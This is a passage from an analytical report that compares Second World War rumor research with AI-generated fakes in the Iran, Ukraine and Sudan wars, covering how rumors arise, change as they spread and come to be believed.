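Wedge rumors were the largest class in both collections, although Knapp relied heavily on stories that readers mailed in and the OWI on talk that its correspondents overheard. This agreement makes it more likely that wedge rumors really were common in conversation. The OWI's "substantial number" of curiosity rumors is harder to reconcile with Knapp's collection, in which only 6.7 percent of rumors fell outside his main classes. One explanation is that hardly anyone bothered to mail in an idle story. The tale of the factory worker whose head exploded after she had her hair permed is alarming, but it doesn't seem to blame anybody or concern the war.

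The OWI also listed the targets of most of the hate rumors then in circulation. The 15 entries include Jews, Catholics, Black Americans, farmers, business, labor, unions, draft boards, the English, the Russians, and the Red Cross blood donor service. Some had long been targets of prejudice, while others, such as the rationing boards, existed only because of the war.

### Did the enemy start them?

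The OWI compared specific rumors with specific themes in enemy propaganda since Pearl Harbor to find out whether the Axis was responsible. If Americans had been repeating German radio, the rumors should have closely matched the propaganda. The OWI found "a relatively low relation between the two", though it gave no figure.

The comparison would miss a rumor that an enemy agent started in a bar and no station ever broadcast. The OWI had little doubt that agents and sympathizers were planting rumors. It concluded that many hate rumors began as symptoms of American social and economic problems, and that enemy propagandists then often picked them up and tried to spread them further.

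Knapp and Allport had already reached a similar view. Knapp thought that probably only a small percentage of the rumors were Axis-inspired and that most arose from frustration, much as a man whose boss has shouted at him goes home and shouts at his wife. In The Harvard Crimson's *Rumors and Propaganda Broadcast On Radio Aid Axis, Allport Thinks*, Allport agreed that few had "actually originated in Berlin". But he also said that about 10 percent of the radio audience, or nearly seven million people, often listened to foreign shortwave programs, and that some of them repeated what they heard to feel important. The OWI called the audience for enemy shortwave very small. Both could be right, since Allport's figure covers all foreign stations and presumably includes the BBC.

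Investigators traced some rumors to people at home. In 1943 people accused members of the Women's Army Auxiliary Corps of being prostitutes, and the New England Historical Society's *The Boston Herald Rumor Clinic of World War II* reports that American soldiers started these stories. Smithsonian magazine writes that Axis propagandists planted many of the wartime rumors, but the Office of War Information's comparison doesn't support a claim that strong.

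The OWI warned editors and civic groups not to blame the enemy too readily. People who heard that the Axis was behind every rumor might decide that its propaganda was unbeatable, or tune in to its shortwave broadcasts because everyone else seemed to be listening. The OWI suggested telling people that a rumor helped the enemy, without claiming that the enemy had invented it. This advice suited a government that wanted calm, but Home Intelligence in Britain found the OWI's paper "almost completely in line" with its own experience.

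### What the Iran war fakes show

Knapp could assume that the people telling and hearing a rumor were on the same side, so he could classify a story about a sunken American ship as a fear rumor. A video on X reaches supporters of both sides within minutes, so the same clip can be a fear rumor for one side and a wish rumor for the other.

The table sorts some of the main kinds of generated content from the Iran war by the feelings of two audiences.

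| What the fake shows | For supporters of Iran's government | For supporters of the US war effort |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln on fire | Wish | Fear |
| A satellite view of a destroyed American radar in Qatar | Wish | Fear |
| American soldiers protesting | Wish | Fear, or anger at the soldiers |
| American prisoners of war | Wish | Fear |
| A child's bloody backpack after the strike on the Minab school | Grief and anger at the enemy | An accusation against their own forces |

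Most of these fakes are wishes from Iran's point of view. Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS told the fact-checking site PolitiFact (Tuquero, 2026) that the regime's story of the war depends on presenting Iran as "oppressed yet militarily victorious". The image of the burning ship shows the victory. Iran's embassy in Austria posted the backpack image to show the oppression, and that image was AI-generated, although the strike was real.

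Pictures like the backpack are closer to the atrocity stories of the First World War than to any of Knapp's thousand rumors. They also fit the prediction that content reflects existing feelings, but so does almost any war picture, since viewers will usually hope for, dread or resent what it shows. The prediction would be more informative if it specified which feeling will dominate. Knapp's 1942 rumors are a poor guide to that, because only 2 percent of them expressed wishes, and wishful fakes are now among the most common.

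In the war in Ukraine, too, the same clip could mean different things to each side. AFP's *As Ukraine battles for key city, pro-Russian accounts wage AI war* describes dozens of generated videos of Ukrainian soldiers surrendering their weapons or weeping on the way to the front, which circulated during the battle for the city of Pokrovsk. A Russian viewer could enjoy them as news of a coming victory, while a Ukrainian with a brother near Pokrovsk could see them as confirmation of the family's fears.

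### Where are the wedge rumors?

The evidence from these wars contains little generated content that attacks a group on the viewer's own side. The closest examples from the Iran war are the fake protests by American soldiers, which the New York Times found among its 110 items. An American who believes them may conclude that the troops are disloyal or no longer trust the government. An American who shares the backpack picture to condemn the US military is also expressing hostility towards their own side. But none of this resembles the many rumors in 1942 about Jews, farmers and rationing boards.

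One likely reason is that wedge rumors rarely need pictures. "Jews are evading the draft" describes what a whole group supposedly does, which no single video could show. Video generators depict events, such as a ship burning or a soldier waving a flag. People who want to attack a minority can do it in a sentence, as they did in 1942. The people who verify war footage also focus on explosions and troop movements, so they would seldom see a post blaming immigrants for gasoline prices. The scarcity of wedge rumors in their tallies is therefore weak evidence that people have stopped telling them.

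The evidence is better for wedge messages that don't depend on generated images. In March 2026 the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University identified about 60 accounts on X, Instagram and Bluesky that it linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The operators posed as Latina women from Texas and California, or as people from the British Isles, and posted about immigration and Scottish independence. Darren Linvill, the hub's co-director, said that such campaigns aim to divide the populations of Iran's rivals. The OWI said the Axis was doing much the same thing by worsening quarrels that Americans already had. After the war began with the strikes of 28 February, however, the accounts switched to praising the regime, apparently because the operators preferred defending Iran to dividing its enemies.

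Governments also use wedge messages against their own citizens. Alimardani told PolitiFact that the most consistent target of Iran's information operations is its own population during unrest. During several years of protests, including those of 2026, the regime tried to discredit demonstrators and falsely claimed that foreigners were behind them. The Americans who blamed unions or draft boards in 1942 were mostly venting, whereas the regime spread its claims deliberately.

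### Russian videos of captured villages

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank that maps the front line in Ukraine every day, published the most detailed study of generated videos that appear to show Russian soldiers in places Russia did not hold (Bern, 2026, *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine*). Many of the videos show a soldier waving a flag. The makers include recognizable buildings or landmarks so that analysts who check the location will find that it matches the claim.

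ISW found at least 35 videos from June to August 2026 that it suspected of AI alteration. Commercial detection software rated 10 of them as altered with high confidence. For the other 25, ISW relied more on visible mistakes. In a July video from near the village of Bilyi Kolodyaz, for example, the flag-bearer is far too large for the landscape and then vanishes. Bern also warns that newer fakes increasingly get past the software, so a low score does not prove that a video is unaltered. Ukraine still controlled most of the settlements in question on 31 August.

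The software traced the fakes to two video generators, OpenAI's Sora and ByteDance's Seedance. Both tools were on public sale, so this does not identify who made the fakes.

The timing of some videos is more helpful for working out who started them. On 3 July Vladimir Putin held a staged meeting at which commanders exaggerated their progress in Kostyantynivka. At least four suspected or confirmed fake videos of soldiers waving flags there appeared that day and the next. Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov then said that Putin had stressed the city's capture in a call with Donald Trump. Other videos contradicted reports of Russian losses. Two days after Ukraine announced that it had retaken 26 settlements in the Oleksandrivka area, a Russian channel posted footage of Russian soldiers supposedly still holding several of them.

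Bern concludes that the videos are part of a deliberate campaign to make a Russian victory look inevitable. But ISW also describes the production as a grassroots effort by military bloggers and some army units, with the Defense Ministry and the state news agency TASS posting some of the results. *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports that ISW team leader Daniel Mealie told the Financial Times that individual units, not a central program, were behind the fakes. The campaign and grassroots accounts can both be true if units make the videos and the ministry uses the ones it likes. The coincidence with Putin's meeting doesn't prove there was a deliberate campaign, because units would also hurry to produce evidence for a capture their superiors had just announced.

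The Financial Times' sources offered a simpler motive. They said Putin demands advances, so a commander who has taken nothing still has to report something, and each officer passes the claim up to the next. By this account, fake flags are meant partly for the maker's own superiors. ISW's assessment of 5 December 2026 supports this account. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026), the military analyst Rob Lee said the Russian command had recently removed a regiment commander near the city of Dobropillya who had presented altered videos as proof of advances. If this is correct, at least some senior officers didn't want the fakes and may have believed them.

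The Russian videos also differ from the wartime pattern in what followed setbacks. In America in 1942, defeats brought stories that blamed other Americans. Kyiv Post's *Russia Floods Info Space With AI War Videos as Gains Stall* reports that ISW found the fake victories increased as Russia's real advances slowed. The difference makes sense if the Russian videos came from people whose careers depended on success, such as regiment commanders, who had to explain defeats that American civilians could simply complain about.

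### Governments, hidden accounts and click farms

The source is easiest to identify when a government posts a fake under its own name, as the Iranian embassy in Austria and the Tehran Times did. Even then, the evidence shows only who posted the picture. Someone else may have made it, and an embassy employee may have copied it from a stranger's account.

Investigators have to infer who runs a hidden account. Meta announced in March 2026 that it had removed 294 Instagram accounts, eight Facebook accounts and two Facebook pages that it linked to Iran. The supposed owners included an American political scientist and an Albanian satirical cartoonist. A platform can check login records that outsiders never see, so its attributions deserve more weight than a guess from the style of the posts. But Meta said it had not yet seen new campaigns tied to the war, and that such operations usually take time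 to set up. Most of the fakes from the first weeks of the war therefore can't be attributed to this network.

Alimardani was also cautious about accounts that use AI to spread the regime's story but have no visible link to the regime. Their owners may be sincere supporters or paid contractors, and the posts look the same either way.

Of the people who produce rumors, those who post for money fit the 1942 account least well. Max Lesser of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, saw accounts in India and Pakistan spreading false claims about the war, and some of the accounts appeared to be earning money from it. *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop of Troops* (Wilkins, 2026) describes content farms that post AI-generated videos of American troops, disabled veterans and prisoners of war on Facebook. One account, "America's Honor",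 began posting in July 2026 and had more than 113,000 followers by early October. In one of its videos, an AI-generated soldier asks viewers to remember that he was someone's son.

Such a video is barely a rumor, because its only claim about a current event is the implied one that the soldier is real. But it supports the prediction that content reflects what the audience feels. The owners of America's Honor don't need to love the Army themselves, as long as they know that many Americans do, and they can see from the follower count when they have guessed correctly.

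The prediction about origin holds up less well. Knapp's home-grown rumors came from frustrated civilians who talked to their neighbors. The Russian videos are home-grown only in the sense that Russians made them, much as American soldiers invented the slanders about the WAACs. When an American sees a fake of the USS Abraham Lincoln burning, its maker may be an Iranian official, an Iranian volunteer or someone in Pakistan, and nobody has counted how many fakes come from each.

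The OWI's warning against blaming the enemy has held up better. On 16 March 2026 Trump called Iran "a country based on disinformation" and said it was now using AI too. PolitiFact found that many accounts spreading false claims had no known link to the regime, and Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council complained that the White House seemed set on tying any setback in the war to Iranian disinformation. He also said that Iran's covert propaganda is biased but "rarely wholly invented". Much of it also reaches almost nobody. A 2021 study that Alimardani co-wrote examined more than 9.3 million tweets from Iranian influence operations between 2008 and 2020 and found that over 86 percent of those in Arabic received no interactions.

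## How does a claim change as it is passed on?

Allport and Postman believed that retelling nearly always made a story less accurate. In their best-known experiment, a description of a picture lost about 70 percent of its details after five or six people had repeated it. Theodore Caplow studied American soldiers in the Second World War and found, in *Rumors in War* (1947), that many of their rumors became more accurate as they spread.

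These results probably differ because of who was talking to whom. Allport and Postman's volunteers heard a story once, from one person, and could not ask questions. The soldiers lived together and remembered who had been wrong before. So a claim passed along a chain of strangers should lose details and change to fit what people expect, while a lasting group whose members know their sources should correct it.

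Generated content is an odd test of these predictions, because a copied video looks the same after a thousand reposts. People instead lose or change the caption, any label saying that the video is AI-generated, and its creator's name.

### Twenty details, then six

Real rumors are hard to follow from one person to the next, so Allport and Postman created rumors in a laboratory. They used serial reproduction, in which each person repeats what the previous person said. The paper in Schramm describes the steps.

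The experimenters projected a slide of a dramatic scene, such as a battle, while six or seven volunteers waited in the next room. One volunteer came in and stood where they could not see the screen, and someone described the picture to them in about 20 details. The experimenters asked each volunteer to repeat the description as accurately as possible to the next one who came in, while an audience compared each version with the picture. More than 40 groups took part, including college students, Army trainees, police officials, hospital patients and schoolchildren.

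Stories lost the most detail in the early retellings. Across the 11 experiments that Allport and Postman averaged, a story with 20 details would have had about six left by the fifth or sixth retelling. After that it was so short that people could repeat it almost word for word. Allport and Postman concluded that a chain of people forgets as much in a few minutes as one person forgets in weeks.

Researchers called the loss of details in retelling **leveling**, and the added emphasis on the few that survive **sharpening**. An unusual word could survive because it was unusual. In one series, every volunteer repeated that a man was "remonstrating" with a boy who was stealing. Volunteers also described a stationary subway train as moving and put past events in the present tense.

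**Assimilation** is the way a story changes to fit the listener's habits, interests and feelings. The battle scene included a Red Cross truck loaded with explosives, but volunteers usually reported that it carried medical supplies, as they would expect of a Red Cross truck. They also moved a drugstore from the middle of a block to the corner. When police officers retold a scene that included a policeman, they made the story mostly about him and took his side.

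German troops invading Belgium in the First World War made similar changes. They told each other that priests were urging civilians to murder them and that there were machine guns in the church towers. According to a 1916 study by Fernand van Langenhove, which *Rumor* summarizes, the troops had expected no resistance and made sense of the Belgian army's guerrilla tactics using their ideas about the French irregulars of 1870.

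Allport and Postman used their results to reject the popular idea that rumors grow like snowballs as they spread. But after the murder of a 15-year-old girl, Peterson and Gist found that people kept adding details about the man they suspected, such as his absence from a party on the night of the crime. Both findings could be right if each rumor gets shorter while the number of rumors grows.

Allport and Postman admitted that the experiment differed from ordinary life in five ways, but argued that four of them made the laboratory reports more accurate than real rumors: the volunteers had an audience, were trying to be accurate, repeated the story at once and had no personal stake in it. But volunteers without an audience gave about twice as many details, so the 70 percent figure probably exaggerates how fast a story shrinks between friends. The fifth difference was that volunteers could not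 question the person who told them the story, which was the main thing Caplow's soldiers could do that they could not.

### The razor

One slide showed a white man holding a razor while he argued with a Black man. In more than half of the experiments with this picture, the last version put the razor in the Black man's hand. Several versions had him threatening the white man with it.

Allport and Postman did not claim to know why the razor moved from the white man to the Black man in retellings. Hatred or fear of Black people might have caused the change, but a common stereotype of the time linked Black men with razors, and people could repeat it without feeling any hostility. Black volunteers almost always left out the men's race when they retold the story.

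Many later writers cited the razor as proof that racial stereotypes make eyewitnesses misremember what they saw, although nobody in the chain had seen the picture. Treadway and McCloskey concluded in *Effects of racial stereotypes on eyewitness performance* (1989) that this claim rested on inaccurate accounts of the study. They had already described the errors in *Cite unseen* (1987).

The same mistake appears in popular writing. A 1959 magazine article, *The Razor Moves from the White Man to the Negro*, says the experimenters showed the picture to the first student, who then described it to the second. It also reports 8 to 10 retellings, though Allport and Postman used six or seven people. The caption of Macmillan's textbook figure *Spreading Rumors* describes the shift as a change in "people's memories of the event".

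These accounts of the experiment changed much as the volunteers' stories had. They lost the detail about where the first volunteer stood and came to describe a more familiar kind of experiment, in which people look at a picture and try to remember it. The original paper was in print and anyone could check it, but an exact copy of the evidence doesn't keep a story accurate if the people repeating the story don't look at the copy.

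*Rumours greatly exaggerated* (Boon and Davies, 1987) reports the test that people wrongly credited to Allport and Postman. Boon and Davies showed 107 students slides of a knifing on the London Underground. Half of the students saw two white men, and half saw a Black man and a white man. A white man held the knife in both versions. The students took memory tests 45 minutes later. Those who had seen the Black man were less accurate, but only if they took a recognition test before a recall test. Stereotypes may therefore affect what witnesses remember, but the evidence is much weaker than the popular version of the razor story suggests.

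The correction also limits what we can infer about war videos from the razor result. That result came from people who depended on someone else's description of a picture, whereas a person who receives a video can look at it.

### Soldiers who checked

Caplow studied how news passed informally among American soldiers in the South Pacific. According to *Rumor*, most men in danger tried to check what they heard. If officials denied a detail, it dropped out of the story. Rumors moved along a few regular paths, to people who had welcomed earlier ones, and men who proved unreliable tended to lose their place in the network. Soldiers did distort numbers, however.

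Schachter and Burdick's planted rumor, which spread among girls at the same school, also showed no distortion at all.

Caplow observed these groups without setting up a comparison, so his study can't show which of their habits mattered most. The soldiers also had advantages that many civilians lacked. They evidently believed official denials, whereas most students in the Pearl Harbor survey doubted the official report. And if they heard a rumor that their unit was about to move, they would soon know whether it was true.

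Altay, Claidière and Mercier (2020), in *It happened to a friend of a friend*, argue that named sources make a large difference. Rumors in small groups of soldiers or coworkers are nearly always true, and they tend to come with a named source, as in "John told me". The listener can judge whether John would know, and can blame him if the story is wrong. False rumors are more likely to be attributed to "everybody" or to a friend of a friend.

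Altay and his coauthors also tested how people describe a rumor's source when they repeat it. In four studies, 1,824 online participants read about threats such as a serial killer in town, and in some of the studies they had to warn their best friend. They tended to shorten the source. Someone whose friend had said "a friend told me" would say that the rumor came from a friend, leaving out one of the two people.

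Shortening the chain of sources also makes a story more believable. In one study, participants heard a rumor from a friend, who said it came from someone whose father was in a position to know. They rated its plausibility at 4.11 out of 7. When the friend accurately mentioned one more person in between, the rating was 3.33. A repeat of the study found a smaller gap, 3.68 against 3.19. Both differences are modest, and the stories were invented.

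### When the copy is exact

A repost passes on the file itself, so nobody has to remember what was in it.

| | Story that people retell | File that people copy |
|---|---|---|
| Details | About 70 percent disappear in five or six retellings | Nearly all survive |
| Opening label, such as "this is a battle scene" | Usually survives | Can disappear in one step |
| Source | Often shrinks to "a friend" | Often becomes the latest account to post the file |
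| Earlier versions | Usually gone | Often still online |

The biggest difference between the laboratory stories and online content is the label. In the laboratory, the label was one of the parts most likely to survive retelling, because listeners heard it first and used it to understand the rest. Online, the equivalent information is often in the caption or on the maker's profile, and anyone who saves the file and uploads it again leaves that information behind.

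In June 2025, the Tehran Times' official X account posted an aerial video of a city in ruins with the caption "#Breaking Doomsday in Tel Aviv". Factnameh found that the video came from an Arabic-language TikTok account that regularly makes AI-generated scenes of "fantasy destruction". The TikTok account's followers presumably knew the scene was invented, but the newspaper presented it to its own followers as news.

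The caption fits Allport and Postman's account fairly well. It is very short, and the word "Breaking" presents an imaginary event as current, much as their volunteers described past events in the present tense. Recycled footage also always presents a past event as current.

But a spoken story changed a little with each retelling, while a single post turned this fantasy into news. It is also unclear whether anyone at the newspaper was mistaken. An editor may have found the clip without its source and believed it, or taken it straight from TikTok and known what it was. Leveling and assimilation describe honest errors, so they would apply only if the editor believed the clip was real.

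The Tehran Times left the post online after Factnameh debunked the video and X users attached a Community Note. A soldier who kept passing on stories like this might have lost his listeners, but the newspaper still had a large audience for its fake radar picture the following year.

In March 2024 a recording circulated on X in which Hemedti, the commander of Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, appeared to conspire before the war with leaders of the Forces for Freedom and Change, a civilian political coalition. Members of the public had made it with AI. According to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, people in Sudan made such material as sarcasm or to raise awareness. Although the recording was declared AI-generated, people later shared it as authentic, and national television broadcast it.

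If the recording began as sarcasm, Knapp would not have counted it as a rumor, since he excluded jokes. It became a rumor when people passed it on as a real conversation, which required no change to the audio. The government was at war with Hemedti, so the state broadcaster may have found the story easy to accept. Allport and Postman's volunteers changed details that didn't fit their expectations. People who passed on the recording dropped the declaration, the only detail that didn't fit.

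The television broadcaster also gave a fake recording official support, whereas denials by the officials in Caplow's study helped to remove false details from soldiers' rumors.

These two cases are well known because they went wrong. Cases where the label stays in place attract no attention, so these two can't show how often people keep it.

Professional networks with known sources can fail too. Der Spiegel removed AI-generated pictures of Iran that had reached it through a chain of agencies. Its editors knew their immediate supplier, but that supplier was relying on somebody else, much like the friend whose friend has a father in the police. The magazine corrected itself, as the prediction about lasting groups implies it should, but only after publishing the pictures.

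Exact copies help people trace a claim. Factnameh could match the Tehran Times video to the TikTok account because the video had not changed. Knapp knew that the story of the drowned nurses began with a coal ship, but he had no earlier copies that would show who added the nurses.

### Does assimilation now happen when someone makes the picture?

Image generators learn from large collections of existing pictures, so they may make a scene look more typical before anyone shares it. In *Generic visuality of war*, Makhortykh and Bareikytė (2025) examined this in two generators, the American Midjourney and the Russian Kandinsky, which belongs to a majority state-owned bank.

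In March 2024 they asked each generator for "a professional photo" of each of 41 Ukrainian cities and towns. Each request described the place as under attack, occupied or liberated and named either Russia or NATO as responsible, for a total of 246 combinations per generator. The NATO requests were deliberately fictional, but Midjourney still produced a picture for every one, including an attack on Kyiv. Kandinsky answered only 51 percent of its requests and refused every one about a Russian attack.

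Ruined buildings dominated the generated pictures, and in Kandinsky's they made up more than 70 percent of everything the researchers coded. The pictures showed few people and hardly any dead or wounded. Some of Midjourney's pictures of southern Ukraine had snow-capped mountains, which do not exist there.

The clearest case of assimilation involved Mariupol and Popasna, which the war had destroyed. When the request described them as occupied by Russia, Midjourney mostly produced attractive, undamaged cities with Orthodox churches. The researchers suggest that the word "Russia" brought up a stereotype of an Orthodox country. As with the medical supplies in the Red Cross truck, a familiar association replaced the facts. But here the error took only one step, and the person who typed the request need not have shared the stereotype.

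Makhortykh and Bareikytė warn against generalizing, because generators give different results each time and both models have changed since 2024. People who make fakes can also correct for generic pictures by including local landmarks, as the makers of the Russian flag videos did. Assimilation by the generator is therefore a bigger problem when the maker doesn't know or care what the place looks like.

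In those cases the picture is already leveled when it starts to circulate, with few details that tie it to one place, so people can easily attach it to another. In June 2025 people shared a picture of a huge crater as evidence of an Iranian strike on Israel. The picture showed an unnamed city and came from an art account that had published it before the war began.

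## Who believes false claims in wartime?

The people who mistook a crater from an art account for the result of an Iranian strike had very little evidence in the picture. The wartime researchers would have expected their feelings about the war to matter more than the picture. That view and later surveys in conflict zones lead to two predictions. First, people should believe a false claim because it fits their attitudes, because they distrust the authorities or because they have heard it before, more than because the forgery is good. Second, audiences far from an event should be easier to fool than people who live near it.

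Both predictions hold up fairly well for claims that people hear or read. They are harder to judge for AI-generated content because the surveys asked about claims in words, and the main evidence on AI-generated recordings, from Sudan, consists of comments under two posts.

### Twelve rumors in Syracuse

The best wartime evidence on belief comes from a survey in Syracuse, New York, which measured belief directly, unlike the rumor collections. The psychologist Floyd Allport, Gordon Allport's older brother, ran it with his colleague Lepkin. According to TIME's *Who Believes Rumors?*, Allport asked a cross section of 537 residents about twelve false rumors then circulating about rationing.

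The most popular rumor, believed by 45 percent of the residents, was that a prominent government official had three cars and a large underground tank of gasoline for his personal use. Only 13 percent believed that producers' storage tanks were so full that tankers were dumping gasoline at sea. Both rumors were about the same rationed product, so its importance can't explain the gap. Many people probably already suspected powerful men of cheating, but to believe the dumping rumor they had to accept that oil companies were throwing away something they could sell.

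TIME also reports that one in four residents believed at least one rumor, partly or fully. That can't be right if 45 percent believed the story about the official. One in four may have been the average share who believed each of the twelve rumors, but this isn't clear from the magazine's short item.

People who objected to rationing, opposed Roosevelt's New Deal or tended to find fault were among the most likely to believe the rumors. Mechanics, clerks, salesmen, housewives and older people were too. People with relatives or close friends in combat overseas believed the rumors less than people who were making smaller sacrifices.

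That last result is surprising if worry makes people credulous, because these families had the most to worry about. But rumors about rationing gave people an excuse to resent a sacrifice more than they warned of danger, and a family with a son at the front probably had stronger reasons to accept going without gasoline. Allport concluded that frustration, a guilty conscience and love of a good story made people receptive to rumors. Guilt would work in a similar way to resentment, since a man who buys extra gasoline on the black market may be glad to hear that an official has a whole tank of it.

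The survey supports the prediction that belief follows attitudes, but Allport measured both at the same time, so the results can't show which came first. Someone who believes a rumor that officials are hoarding gasoline has a good reason to start objecting to rationing.

### Hearing a claim again

Allport and Lepkin also found that people more readily believed rumors they had heard before, as *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* notes. A survey can't prove that repetition caused the belief. People who disliked rationing probably heard more of these rumors, because their friends disliked it too, and were also more willing to believe them. Believing a rumor may also have helped people remember hearing it.

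Experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decides who hears what. In the usual design, people first read a list of true and false statements. Later they rate how true each statement on a second list is, where some of the old statements are mixed with new ones. They tend to give the repeated statements higher ratings, whether or not those statements are true. Psychologists call this the truth effect.

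A meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues found that repeating a statement raised its truth rating by about 0.5 standard deviations on average. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a typical repeated statement would get a higher rating than about 69 percent of new ones. The effect was much larger when experimenters did not tell people how many of the statements on the first list were true, and social media users also lack this information about the posts they see.

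Repetition can increase belief in a claim even when the claim is highly implausible or contradicts what people already know, according to experiments cited by Bowes and Fazio (2026) in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* The effect could still be present after a month. Most of this research uses trivia, although *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* lists studies that found the same effect for rumors and fake news.

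Generated content may add to the effect. In the experiments, people see the same sentence twice, but someone who followed the Iran war on X could have seen several different videos of the Abraham Lincoln on fire, each seemingly filmed by a different witness. Five apparent witnesses probably persuade people more than one sentence read five times, though the experiments don't establish this.

### Thailand and the Philippines

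Greenhill and Oppenheim (2017), in *Rumor Has It*, asked similar questions in two places with long-running insurgencies. Poynter (2017) reports that in 2012 interviewers visited the homes of 1,600 people from conflict zones and 400 from a more peaceful area in southern Thailand, and 1,500 people on the Philippine island of Mindanao. In each country, they asked whether people had heard one rumor about security and one about the economy, and how much they believed each.

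Greenhill and Oppenheim found that people were more likely to believe a rumor if it fit their view of the world, if they felt in danger or if they had heard it before. They found no evidence that education, income, age or gender determined who believed rumors.

This seems to contradict the Syracuse survey, in which men, older people and people in certain occupations believed more rumors. But TIME reports that men probably believed more than women because they were generally more hostile to rationing and had heard more rumors, which are two of the three factors from Thailand and the Philippines. Among Syracuse men and women who were equally hostile and had heard equally many rumors, the gap might well disappear. The same could be true of mechanics or salesmen, who spend their days talking to customers and coworkers.

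Many proposals for countering false content assume that better-educated people resist it. Shimizu Ikutarō doubted this in 1937, and the 2012 surveys support his doubt, though they may have missed a small effect of schooling. Greenhill told Poynter that any given rumor has an audience and that there is a rumor "even you" will believe.

People who were more receptive to rumors were also more likely to think that the conflict could not be resolved. Greenhill and Oppenheim suggest that rumors can make peace harder to reach. But the same correlation would appear if people who had given up on peace were readier to believe the worst.

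### People who live near the bombing

The prediction about distance comes mainly from the political scientist Daniel Silverman. In the introduction to *Seeing Is Disbelieving* (2024), Silverman argues that a person's beliefs about a war depend on the information they get and on how much they need to get it right. Suppose two people dislike the United States and hear that an American air strike killed only civilians. One lives in a distant city, gets the news from a television channel that shares the dislike, and loses nothing by being wrong. The other lives in the town that the planes keep hitting. This person's neighbors saw what the bomb struck, and their own safety may depend on knowing whom the Americans are targeting. The first person is therefore freer than the second to believe what suits them.

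The argument covers facts about the past and present, such as who bombed a place, but not opinions about who deserves to win. A family near the front can know which side fired and still blame the other side for the war.

Silverman tests the argument in Pakistan, Iraq and Syria. Pakistanis in general saw the American drone campaign in the northwestern tribal areas as indiscriminate. Three databases that track the strikes using different methods all indicate that the strikes did not mainly kill civilians. People who lived in the tribal areas did not share this misperception. This interpretation depends on the databases being accurate, because without them the difference between locals and other Pakistanis would show only that they disagreed.

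*Proximity to the Fighting and the Puncturing of Factual Bias in Iraq* (Silverman, 2024) provides a more precise test, using a nationwide survey about the American-led coalition's air strikes against the Islamic State. One false claim was that the coalition was mainly targeting the Popular Mobilization Forces, Shia-led militias that were nominally its allies. The monitoring group Airwars had found only a few dozen credible reports of such strikes out of more than 10,000. Another false claim was that the strikes benefited the Islamic State.

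The survey recorded whether each person had lived under the Islamic State, and Silverman matched the answers to a map of the strikes. False beliefs were widespread, and political loyalties and choice of news sources both contributed to them. But people who had lived under the Islamic State or lived near the strikes were significantly less likely to hold them. Silverman, Kaltenthaler and Dagher had reported the same pattern in a journal article also titled *Seeing is disbelieving*.

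People near the strikes may have differed from other Iraqis to begin with. The Islamic State held mostly Sunni areas, and people there had less reason to sympathize with Shia militias or to believe that the Americans were persecuting them. The survey measured political orientation, which helps separate the effect of living near the strikes from that of prior political views. The pattern also appeared in Pakistan, where the politics were different, so prior views are less likely to explain it.

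The Syrian evidence is the weakest because it measures refugees' confidence, not their accuracy. Silverman analyzed interviews with Syrian refugees in Turkey, which the political scientist Justin Schon had shared. Refugees who had spent longer in wartime Syria, seen a wider range of events and relied on their own experience were much more confident that they could tell true information from false.

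Schon's *How Narratives and Evidence Influence Rumor Belief in Conflict Zones* draws on more than 200 interviews with Syrian refugees in Jordan and Turkey, which probably include many of the same conversations. The refugees judged a new claim by combining their own knowledge, their opinion of the source and discussion with others, much as Caplow's soldiers did. But Schon's conclusion was less comforting, because they usually could not separate evidence from the stories that political leaders told about the war. Their checking did limit what propagandists could get away with.

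### Does danger make people more credulous or less?

Greenhill and Oppenheim found that people who felt threatened were more likely to believe rumors, while Silverman found that people close to the violence were harder to fool. Both results could be right, because the first study measured how threatened people felt and the second measured how close they were to violence. People can feel threatened by an insurgency that has never reached their village, while those who live beside a bombed road can know exactly what happened there.

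Whether local people believe a false claim also depends on what it is about. A person who lives near a bridge can see whether it is still standing, but has no such advantage in judging a rumor about a secret deal between the government and the rebels, and fear may then push them to believe it. Local people will therefore probably resist false claims about public events but be as easy to fool as anyone else about secret ones.

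Many of the fakes from the recent wars concern public events. The prediction about distance implies that AI-generated pictures of Tel Aviv in ruins would fool few people in Tel Aviv but could fool viewers in Tehran or Jakarta, who could not see the city for themselves. Silverman identifies three groups as especially exposed to false claims, all of them partisan about a war but removed from it: city dwellers in a country with a rural insurgency, citizens of a power that is fighting abroad, and members of a diaspora. The book quotes a Somali community advocate in the United States who said that Somalis abroad "never really knew the facts".

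Iraq in 2026 may be an exception. Shafaq News' *Fake war, real impact* (2026) reports that AI-generated videos of missile interceptions, drone crashes and air strikes in Iraqi provinces were flooding Iraqi social media, and argues that they were changing how Iraqis saw both the war and their own safety. The videos reached people in a country under attack, but a strike in Erbil is a distant event to someone in Basra. The videos would count against Silverman only if they fooled people in the places they showed.

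### Two recordings from Sudan

The evidence so far concerns claims in words. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* examines responses to two audio recordings from the Sudanese war. Its author, Eilaf Mohamed, collected about 100 of the most-liked comments under each of two posts on X, sorted them by whether the commenter trusted the post, and then sorted the distrustful comments by the reasons they gave.

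In March 2024 the news presenter Jonny Gould posted a recording of what he said was a conversation between General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the head of the Sudanese army, and a senior officer. In it al-Burhan seemed to order an attack on civilians and tell soldiers to occupy their homes. The Sudanese fact-checking organization Beam Reports found that the recording was AI-generated.

Investigations showed that the other recording was authentic. It captured the politician Mubarak Ardol talking with two other men about the 2018 revolution and leading politicians, and it embarrassed him when it leaked. In July 2023 he posted a "joint public statement" blaming AI and arguing that anyone could now imitate a voice, "even those who are deceased". Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit politicians seek when they dismiss damaging evidence this way.

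| | Gould's post | Ardol's post |
|---|---|---|
| What the post claimed | The recording was real | The recording was AI-generated |
| What investigators found | It was AI-generated | It was real |
| Comments analyzed | 106 | 105 |
| Distrusted the post | 82.1% | 91.4% |
| Trusted the post | 9.4% | 1.9% |
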